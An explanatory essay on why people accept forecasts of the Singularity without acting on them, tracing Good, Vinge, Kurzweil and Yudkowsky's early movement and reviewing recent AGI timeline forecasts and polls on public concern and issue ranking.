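# Why people may respond to the Singularity as a prediction rather than as a call to action

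## What is the difference between predicting the Singularity and calling for action on it?

The Singularity is a possible future point at which machines more intelligent than humans change the world faster than people can foresee or follow. It is usually described as coming after two earlier stages. The first is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. The second is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Writers disagree about how long each stage would take and whether the Singularity would be good for anyone.

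Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the Singularity since the 1950s, mostly by predicting a date for it and giving reasons for that date. Several also thought that people could affect how it turned out, and should try. An audience can accept the prediction while ignoring the call to action. The belief–action gap is the difference between what people say they expect and what they do about it. It may be a mistake, a sign that people do not quite believe what they say, or a reasonable choice.

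### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in a 1965 paper. He defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good (1962) had earlier imagined starting with a machine as clever as a small lizard, moving on to one with the mind of a baby, and then teaching it how it was built. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter on the history of the idea, Good expected the decisive machine by 1978, at a cost of around $500 million.

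Good also recommended building the machine early, and began his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on doing so. He added that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The film-maker James Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paper's forecast almost always leave out both remarks.

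Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science fiction writer who popularized the term "Singularity", wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think anyone could prevent it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else does it first. But he also wrote that "We are the initiators". He compared the event to an avalanche set off by something small, and thought people were free to choose the initial conditions. Much of what follows in the paper is a list of projects for university departments, including chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and computers.

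The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he describes the Singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes that this is vaguer than the earlier meaning, the arrival of superintelligence. Kurzweil's argument rests on a "law of accelerating returns", under which each generation of tools helps to build the next, so progress is exponential, though most people expect it to be linear. He illustrates this with a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water and returns a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish, since seven doublings multiply the area by 128. Kurzweil uses the story to explain the shape of the curve,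 but he could also have concluded that the owner should have cleared the pads while there were few of them. In the same chapter, he defines a "singularitarian" as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier used the word for activists working to bring about a Singularity for everyone's benefit.

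### How near the forecasters now put it

In 2005, Kurzweil predicted that the Singularity would come in 2045. He has kept that date, though in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) he grants that the subject was far from daily life for most readers in 2005. Others expect the stages before it much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", which could handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from "full AGI", which could also manage exceptional feats such as devising new scientific theories. He earlier gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, with full AGI to follow three to six years later (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). By 25 November 2026, his provisional figure for minimal AGI before 2028 was 65 percent (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*).

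The AI Futures Project, which publishes regular forecasts, has moved in the same direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning, roughly, that an AI company would rather have its automated researchers and no people than the best people and no AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

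Some forecasts are far later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of predictions, reports that a panel of experts and experienced forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. The later date is partly explained by the survey's demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work for no more than five times what a human costs. The panel also answered before AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, that autumn, as recounted in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Forecasters of this kind have also recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against eighteen months of progress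 and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record in geopolitics, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Eighteen months is a short record, but it is evidence against the later dates.

### Forecasts and conditional warnings

A prediction can be an unconditional forecast, such as an astronomer's announcement of an eclipse, which will happen whatever anyone does. It can also be a conditional warning about what will happen unless people act, as when a doctor tells a smoker what ten more years of cigarettes will do. Claims about AI come in both forms, often from the same person, and readers cannot tell from a number alone which form a claim takes.

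The most important claims here concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Suppose, hypothetically, that such a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance if nobody does anything and a 5 percent chance if people make a serious effort. Someone who hears only "10 percent" learns how large the danger is but not that effort would reduce it by five percentage points.

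A forecaster who gives one overall probability makes matters worse, because that probability already includes a guess about how people will behave. If *q* is the chance that people make the effort, then

overall risk = *q* × 5% + (1 − *q*) × 10%

and with *q* at one half the forecaster announces 7.5 percent. Now imagine a second forecaster who thinks effort useless and the risk 7.5 percent either way. The two publish the same number. The first has grounds for urging people to act, and the second has none. Nor does a bigger risk always mean a stronger reason to do something about it: cutting a 90 percent risk to 89 buys one point of safety, and cutting a 3 percent risk to 1 buys two.

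In these terms, Vinge thought the two conditional figures were the same for prohibition, because the machine would arrive whether or not the research was banned. With his avalanche metaphor, he claimed that the figures differ for some other kind of effort.

Good wrote about the intelligence explosion in 1959, 1965 and 1998, but only his first two statements called for action. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he said that the explosion might bring utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he called for building the machine soon. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat later obtained from Good's assistant, he wrote that the word "survival" in the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should perhaps read "extinction". He thought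 international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. This last position is fatalistic, since it treats the outcome as settled whatever anyone does.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* for the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation in San Francisco. They said they did not see it as their job to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly. They added that there would be no point in intervening if the outcome were already fixed.

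Readers can easily miss a forecast's condition even when the forecaster states it. The full title of the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text below it adds, in parentheses, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the next paragraph calls for such a slowdown. Someone who reads only the title sees an unconditional forecast, although Lifland and colleagues were issuing a warning. Forecasters who care about their record have some reason to prefer unconditional forecasts, because a warning that people heed looks false afterwards, as Jonah's did at Nineveh.

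### From hearing to acting

Even a well-worded warning does not lead directly to action. Someone who reads Legg's 65 percent figure in a newspaper, for example, may do nothing about it.

A reader must first believe the prediction, which means expecting the Singularity to happen and not just noting that experts say it will. Belief doesn't always lead to worry. Kurzweil firmly believes in the Singularity and looks forward to it, and another reader might accept the prediction and feel little about it. A reader who sincerely worries about it may still worry more about the rent or a parent in hospital. For the worry to become a priority, the issue needs salience, which is how high it ranks among the problems people have in mind.

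The next step is intention, the decision to do something. It requires efficacy, the belief that one can act and that the action will make a difference. A retired teacher may lack the first part of that belief because she has no idea what to do about AI, while a congressional aide may know what to do but think it futile. The reader then has to carry out the intention. People who mean to write to a legislator often don't, because they lack an address or a free evening, or because nobody asks them. Mobilisation addresses this step by getting people who already agree to take part in political action. The last step is persistence, because a law can take years to pass.

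"People believe but do not act" can therefore describe the cheerful believer, the worried parent with more urgent troubles, the aide who thinks it hopeless, the teacher nobody asked, and someone who went to two meetings and stopped. These people have little in common. Better evidence about timelines might sway someone who doubts the forecast, but not the aide, who already accepts it. They have not all made an error, either, since not acting is sensible if the aide is right that the effort is futile.

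The gap can also be wide even if no single step is very hard. If seven in ten of the people who reached each of the six steps got past it, about twelve in a hundred would get past all six. The seven-in-ten figure is invented, and people do not always take the steps in order (someone whose friend brings them to a meeting may pick up the beliefs afterwards). But the example is a reason to be wary of any explanation that attributes the whole gap to a single cause.

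### What acting could mean

Even a reader who wants to act cannot tell from the forecast what to do. One response is to follow the news, revise one's predicted dates and wait. Another is to prepare privately. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes Kurzweil telling an audience in 2024 that from 2029 medicine would give diligent people back at least a year of life for every year that passed, which makes looking after one's health until then the obvious plan. A third response is to invest. Nathan Benaich runs a venture capital firm, and Lee reports that his list of predictions for the coming year ends with "AGI 2027".

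One can also act by building the AI, as Good urged in 1965. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, and his company is among those trying to build it. The company also shows an interest in steering, meaning work on how the change turns out. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) describes its new body for questions such as safety and how to give everyone a stake in the growth that AI brings. Steering was also the Singularity Institute's aim when it proposed research on AI whose benevolent motives would stay stable as it improved itself. Finally, one can try to stop the change or slow it down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. More than half the AI researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm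 over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favour slowing or stopping frontier development, though saying so in a survey is far less than acting on it.

Someone who buys shares in a chip-maker because of Legg's 65 percent forecast has believed a prediction and acted on it. So has an engineer who joins DeepMind for the same reason. People who complain that the public does not act on AI usually mean that it does not try to steer or stop AI development. That complaint is narrower, and it depends on further views about what would be good and what would work. For forecasters who hold such views, advocacy may leave less time for forecasting. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast was late partly because they had been rushing to publish a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

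## How did the early Singularity movement try to turn belief into work?

Around 2000, a small movement tried to turn people who expected the Singularity into people who worked on it. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was twenty and had never been to college. He began by redefining the word "Singularitarian", which Mark Plus had coined but done little with. At the time it meant someone who advocated the idea that technology would bring about a singularity. Yudkowsky wanted the word for his movement, so he asked Plus for ownership of it, and Plus agreed. Yudkowsky then defined it "to involve activism", as he later put it in a remark preserved on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

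### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a Singularitarian as "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Believing the event possible or probable was no longer enough. He put activism on a rough scale, with 25 percent for people who help when an opportunity comes along, 50 for people who look for opportunities, and 80 for people who plan and create them. He also admitted that many in the movement were less active than they would have liked, and that for now their activism "may consist simply of waiting for something to do". So there was a gap between belief and action even among people who had joined a mailing list for activists, because, by his account, they were willing to act but had no tasks.

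One of the nine principles dealt with fatalism. Yudkowsky insisted that the Singularity would be a natural event, meaning that it would happen because people made it happen. He used "destiny" for anything that would happen whatever people did. He wrote that people who believed in a destined Singularity were welcome as long as they kept quiet about it, though he acknowledged that this was putting it a bit strongly.

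Another principle, Independence, was meant for people who might not act because others weren't acting. If every other Singularitarian died, the last one was supposed to carry on alone. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to write an AI. Alice gives Bob a million dollars and Bob hires Carol, but Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the other two to reach a private goal. Yudkowsky conceded that this was controversial and more a possibility than a fact. The principle requires recruits to care so much about the result that nobody else's conduct matters to them, and few people care that much.

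Adherents did not have to agree about what would come after the Singularity. Yudkowsky thought that someone who expected only very fast growth and an end to hunger should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expected people to live on as software in private paradises. If he was right, a more detailed forecast does little to help a reader decide what to do. For motivation, he pointed to the 150,000 people who die every day. He wrote that he could face any of the world's miseries without guilt because he was working to end all of them.

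He wanted people to work on building a superintelligence. He argued that someone would sooner or later create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience, so humanity's best chance was to create one as fast as possible. He thought delay would leave many living people to die of old age, and that the coercion needed to enforce it would push the research into the hands of rogue states or terrorists. For similar reasons, he opposed bans even on technologies he feared. He expected nanotechnology, which builds materials atom by atom, to lead to a short worldwide war, but he still spoke out against regulating it, partly because he thought a legislator who regulated nanotechnology would soon move on to AI. He wrote that suppressing technologies was like trying to steer a car by shooting out its tires. The movement therefore offered little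 to do for readers who took the forecast as a reason to petition or protest, as today's campaign groups do.

### The plan and its intended audience

On the same day, 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published a work programme, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than project it. The target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for having an AI ready before nanotechnological weapons could wipe out humanity, not the dates he thought most likely.

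Under the plan, volunteers would write an open-source AI architecture, much as volunteers had written the Linux operating system. Companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to develop, and an industry would grow up around it. With that industry's help, a dedicated team would build a "seed AI", which would start out less intelligent than a human but redesign itself repeatedly until it was far more intelligent than one. A non-profit institute would pay for the prototype and the final project.

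Yudkowsky wanted help from rich sympathisers in Silicon Valley, open-source programmers, chief executives who did not mind using AI, and supercomputer vendors who would either believe in the project or turn a blind eye to it. He mostly wanted quiet from everybody else. His ideal circumstances included no interference from politicians and "no fad television programs about the Singularity". He doubted that the quiet would last, and he saw an ethical question in leaving out "the average guy", but his plan only required that ordinary people not act against the Singularity. The public may have never taken up the cause partly because the movement's founder was not trying to recruit them.

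Yudkowsky had taken a similar view of money since he was seventeen. In *Plan in Advance* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he told a mailing list that any serious push for the Singularity should be funded by venture capital or by "a single rich veteran" of earlier ventures. He thought any other funding risked turning the effort into a cult.

### The Singularity Institute and its donors

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (the organisation's later name). The organisation began taking donations in April 2001. The announcement, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described the organisation's long-term purpose as implementing the Singularity directly.

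By then, Yudkowsky had dropped much of the plan. He now thought a private research team might build the seed AI with fewer resources than he had expected. The institute therefore had no plans for open-source development and perhaps no need for an AI industry, which removed most of the jobs the plan had offered outsiders. The institute started work on Flare, a programming language for AI, in 2001 but cancelled it in 2003. It appointed a volunteer coordinator in 2002. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told supporters that the institute still needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. Supporters who agreed with him but were not exceptional programmers could volunteer or donate money, but otherwise had to wait.

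The institute raised money much as the seventeen-year-old had recommended. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, led a drive in the winter of 2005–06 that matched donations up to $100,000. The institute had moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area a year earlier, and from 2006 to 2012 it held an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, there and elsewhere. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes the party that opened the second Summit in September 2007, which brought about a hundred people from the technology world to Thiel's San Francisco house. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at the Summits at about 1,000 and described the institute as a networking centre for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors.

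Some of the people who came to listen had carefully considered helping and decided against it. GiveWell (2010), which evaluates charities for donors, published a staff member's view that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He planned to attend that year's Summit, but he did not think that giving to the institute was a strong way for a donor to do good. He had judged the danger and the proposed remedy separately and found only the remedy lacking, so it would be odd to call his decision a failure to act on a belief. Such judgments can also change. According to Timelines Wiki, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, gave the institute $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million in 2020.

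By the time of those grants, the institute had stopped trying to draw crowds. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to mathematical research and sold the Summit to Singularity University, a school for entrepreneurs that Ray Kurzweil had co-founded.

### Kurzweil's singularitarians

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* defined "singularitarian" differently, as someone who understands the Singularity and reflects on it, which requires no action. According to LessWrong, others later applied the term to anyone who predicts a Singularity. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the original activists rename themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Outsiders also confused the two groups. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* recalls that a 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky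 went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

The larger difference between them concerns what a reader can change. Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. He takes the speed of progress in 2000 as his unit and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about twenty thousand years of progress. A rough way to get there is to count the first decade as twenty years' worth, the second as forty, and so on for ten decades:

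20 + 40 + 80 + … + 10,240 = 20,460

The date is the only variable in this calculation. No term stands for legislation, a war, a research budget or a decision by the reader, so the law is not a conditional warning. Someone who takes it as a statement of what must happen can check the date, adjust their plans and wait. *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, a critical article, calls the law, understood this way, a "doctrine of faith" in which technology takes over evolution's former role.

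Kurzweil, however, wanted his readers to act. In the prologue, he describes the Tom Swift Jr. novels he loved as a boy, in which the young hero comes up with the idea that saves everyone while working in a basement laboratory. They convinced him that every problem has an idea that solves it, and that people can find that idea and must then put it into practice. He writes that this imperative has shaped his life. He also had a practical reason to take up forecasting. As an inventor in the 1970s, he noticed that most inventions fail because of bad timing, so he made modeling technological trends part of his work, in order to design products for the computers that would exist by the time he finished.

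Kurzweil also used the law to argue against complacency. At a debate on molecular manufacturing, a Nobel laureate dismissed safety concerns about nanotechnology, saying that self-replicating devices were a hundred years away. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was about right at the current rate of progress, but that because the rate was doubling every decade, it would take only twenty-five. (The rough sum above gives the same answer, since twenty, forty and half of eighty add up to a hundred.) A long chapter of the book covers the dangers of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, and includes a programme of defence and a section on protection from "unfriendly" AI.

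Kurzweil does not tell people to do nothing. His law describes the combined output of many inventors, and it would fail if they all stopped working. But he says much more about what inventors should do than about what anyone else should. A bus driver persuaded by his book would have a date to look forward to and some reasons to stay healthy, but little else to act on. Yudkowsky insisted on action, but he had not found much for the bus driver to do either.

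### Complaints about passivity

Thiel made the best-known complaint in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, published as Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*. Cowen asked what number he should look at, after a long nap, to find out whether technological stagnation had ended. Thiel rejected the question because he did not see the future as fixed. He brought up *The Singularity Is Near* and its charts of acceleration, and disagreed that people need only "sit back, eat popcorn, and watch the movie of the future unfold". If everyone took a nap, he said, the stagnation would never end. Thiel was worried that progress would be too slow, and said little there about safety, but the same logic applies to both. If enough people rely on a good outcome arriving by itself, fewer of them do the work that would bring it about.

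David Wood, a British futurist who describes himself on his business card as a singularitarian, criticizes his own side. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, he lists seven attitudes that he calls the "Singularity Shadow". He explains in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism* that a shadow is a set of beliefs that gathers around a philosophy and departs from what is valuable in it. Four of the attitudes are hype, stretching the term to cover too many things, hostility to all regulation, and a preoccupation with the Singularity. The other three, "timescale determinism", "outcome determinism" and "risk complacency", bear directly on passivity.

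Determinism about the date affects people differently from determinism about the outcome. People who think only the date is fixed have a strong reason to work on the outcome, and a deadline for doing so. Those who think the outcome is also fixed, whether they expect paradise or extinction, lack that reason and can at most try to bring a good outcome forward or put a bad one off. Complacency about risk is a milder version of the same attitude, held by people who would admit that things could go wrong but do not expect them to. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, Wood defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks that AGI could arrive within a few decades, that it would be very hard to control, and that it could turn out either terribly or very well.

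Wood mainly worries that critics use these attitudes as an excuse to ignore the Singularity altogether. He also thinks that many people who see how much AGI could matter can see no way to avoid a catastrophe, and out of dread find reasons to put the subject out of their minds. He concludes that they need a credible and attractive picture of a good outcome as well as rational argument. He cites Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death* in support of this psychological hypothesis but offers no data.

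### Hughes on millennialism

The sociologist James Hughes placed both the hopes and the fears in a much older pattern. In *Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty*, written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he quotes Darwin, who reasoned in 1859 that people could look forward with some confidence to a long and secure future because no cataclysm had ever desolated the whole world. Hughes counters that humanity could also regress or disappear.

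Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced with a perfect one, and that a redeemer will come to cast down the wicked and raise up the righteous. He finds it in medieval France and imperial China, and in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which claimed to rest on science or the nation instead of prophecy. He argues that people who think about technological catastrophe fall into millennialist habits, overestimating or underestimating the risk and taking up "fatalistic or inappropriate stances" towards reducing it. The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, summarises the dangers Hughes warns of as utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism.

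The last of these, messianism, can cause inaction even when its leaders are busy, because it leaves everyone else with nothing to do. If a small team of gifted people is going to build the machine that saves the world, other believers can admire and fund the team, but they have no part in the work. Hughes counted the Singularity Institute as the messianic version of the movement. Kurzweil's readers may do nothing because they expect the future to arrive anyway, while the institute's supporters may leave the work to people they consider better qualified.

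Christian history suggests that the details of a prophecy affect how believers behave. Premillennialists expect Christ to return before the thousand years of peace and to put the world right himself, so their main task is to be ready. Postmillennialists expect him to return after that age, which believers must first help to bring about, and many nineteenth-century American reformers held this view. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans and predict responses to existential hazards* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study which found that the kind of story people believe about the end of the world predicts whether they want to prevent global crises, including those involving AI, or ignore them. This correlation does not show that the story causes the response, since people who already feel helpless may prefer stories in which nothing can be done.

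Hughes thinks people can use the energy of millennialism if they watch for its typical mistakes, so he does not want to get rid of it. Cannon makes a similar point from scripture, where he finds precedent for treating dark prophecies as warnings meant to make people work to prevent the events they describe.

### Investors and builders

Some people who heard the forecast did act on it, though seldom to slow anything down. At the 2009 Summit, Thiel read out a list of things that might go wrong and asked the audience to raise their hands for the ones that worried them. A reporter for The New Atlantis, who was in the crowded hall, guessed that about 10 percent raised their hands for robots killing humans, about 30 percent for runaway biotechnology, and about 30 percent for the Singularity taking too long, which drew laughter and applause. Some people probably raised their hands as a joke, but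 Thiel was serious when he said that perhaps the most dangerous possibility was that the Singularity would come too late. He argued that a society that has borrowed against future growth will be in trouble if that growth doesn't come. He wanted faster innovation, and he wanted private companies to provide it.

The movement also helped one of those companies find funding. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the 2010 Summit, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. They met Thiel through the Summit, and he became one of DeepMind's first investors. Legg's history suggests that Kurzweil's charts can also move people to act. He has said in interviews that he became convinced around 2001 that AGI was coming, after reading Kurzweil's earlier book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He then took a doctorate in machine intelligence and tried to build AGI.

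Thiel was also among the backers OpenAI named at its launch in 2015. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, so the remark is weak evidence about OpenAI, but his claim about DeepMind fits the other facts. DeepMind might still have existed without the movement, since Hassabis and Legg had met as researchers at University College London and already had their plan. But they lacked investors. Few people would fund an attempt at AGI at the time, and the Summit was one of the few places to meet someone who might.

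Other believers became researchers. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres's history of the academic study of existential risk, describes the field's first wave as based on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian view of the world. These scholars hoped for a splendid future, which gave them a reason to study what could prevent it. In this small circle, at least, belief led to work, which included both building AI and studying its dangers. Some staff at today's laboratories build AI while fearing those dangers.

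Yudkowsky changed his mind about what the work should be. Between 2000 and 2003, he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and by 2023 he was publicly calling for a halt to the development of advanced AI. A programmer who did as he asked in January 2000 would have spent the next few years trying to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, which he now thinks nobody should do. By his present standards, a reader who found the *Principles* convincing but did nothing made a better choice than that programmer.

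## How wide is the gap between what people expect from AI and what they do about it?

Nearly three in four Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only about 6 percent of voters rank AI among the top two issues. When researchers in three countries offered people a petition about AI and jobs, about 3 percent signed. These figures come from three different groups of people, so they cannot be multiplied. But two of the studies followed the same people from one step to the next, and in each, more than nine in ten dropped out.

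### Belief and worry

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September, found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Only 11 percent were not concerned at all. The poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised concern.

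The words "could" and "potentially" make this question easy to say yes to. Someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes the 73 percent to be the share who believe there is a risk, which is about as much as the wording supports. A stricter question gets a much lower figure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled by the magazine The Argument thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

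Answers also depend on whether the pollster mentions AI. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should share this concern, so the figure should be at least as high as the one for AI, but it is far below Quinnipiac's. Part of the difference must come from the wording, since YouGov's "will cause" is a stronger claim than Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten". But some people probably worry about AI only when a pollster brings it up.

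Concern about AI ending humanity has grown mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned has risen from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45 percent to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar divide, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

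Roser compared five surveys that recruited people at random, excluding polls of panels that anyone can join. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive, though the margin depended on the answers offered. When the Pew Research Center included a middle answer, 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited, 9 percent said they were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle. In 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one. Strong feelings were nearly all negative. In an Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent called it extremely good.

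Most people also want something done. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent held that view in a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that the public would rather slow AI than stop it. Few Americans, then, are inactive because they like things as they are. But telling a pollster that companies should meet standards takes no effort, and respondents do not have to give up any other policy to get this one.

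People in other parts of the world are more positive about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) finds that worry was high in Western countries. Where most people look forward to AI, they have little reason to campaign against it, so the question of why worried people do nothing applies mainly to the West.

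### How high AI ranks among public problems

Someone can be very concerned about AI and still care more about other things. Drawing on political science research, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens, whatever people say in polls that they would prefer. A low ranking for AI favours AI companies because they have lobbyists.

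The Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. People ranked AI low among important problems, behind unemployment, war, mental health and climate change, but only 31 percent were confident that it would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues also write that concern about losing control of AI has been "holding steady" at around 60 percent, based on various polls, including a 2023 British government survey and Seismic's own. These polls differ in their questions and countries, so they are weak evidence of a trend, and the 60 percent is better read as a rough level.

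More recent rankings come from the United States, and they vary with the form of the question. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 percent of voters picked AI from a list as the biggest issue facing the country, and 29 percent picked the cost of living. When they could add a second choice, AI rose to 4 percent and the cost of living to 46 percent. The Argument's poll, taken at about the same time, also allowed two issues, and 6 percent chose AI.

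In October, AP-NORC asked a looser question that let people name several issues as among the most important to their vote. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 35 percent named AI, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 for the cost of living, 69 for health care and 64 for the war with Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and Iran also led Gallup's list that month.

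Echelon's 1 percent in June and AP-NORC's 35 percent in October don't show a trend, because the two questions measure different things. Echelon's voters had to put AI above everything else, while AP-NORC's respondents only had to include it on a list. AI may well have become more important to people over the summer, but finding out would require asking the same question both times.

There is some evidence that AI matters more to voters than the lowest figures suggest. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research found AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. Echelon's figures partly support this, with AI at 4 percent, ahead of abortion at 2 but behind the environment and climate change at 6. These are well-known political issues with large organisations behind them, but all of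 them, like AI, rank far below the price of groceries.

The Argument's poll put both questions to the same voters. Of every 100 voters, 27 thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 25 of those 27 did not list AI among their top two issues. The 2 who did are about 7 percent of the people who expected extinction. Since 6 in 100 voters chose AI altogether, the other 4 came from the 73 who did not think extinction likely, which is between 5 and 6 percent of that group. Rounding could shift these figures by a couple of points, but people who think AI will probably kill everyone appear to be hardly more likely than anyone else to call it a top issue.

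The headline on Jain's report, that these voters "don't care", overstates the results. A voter allowed only two choices may pick health care and the cost of living and still worry a great deal about AI. Some may also have thought the question was about what Congress should deal with this year. Still, it is odd to think the end of humanity is likely and rank it below inflation. One explanation is that these voters do not believe it in the same way that they believe they will have to pay their rent.

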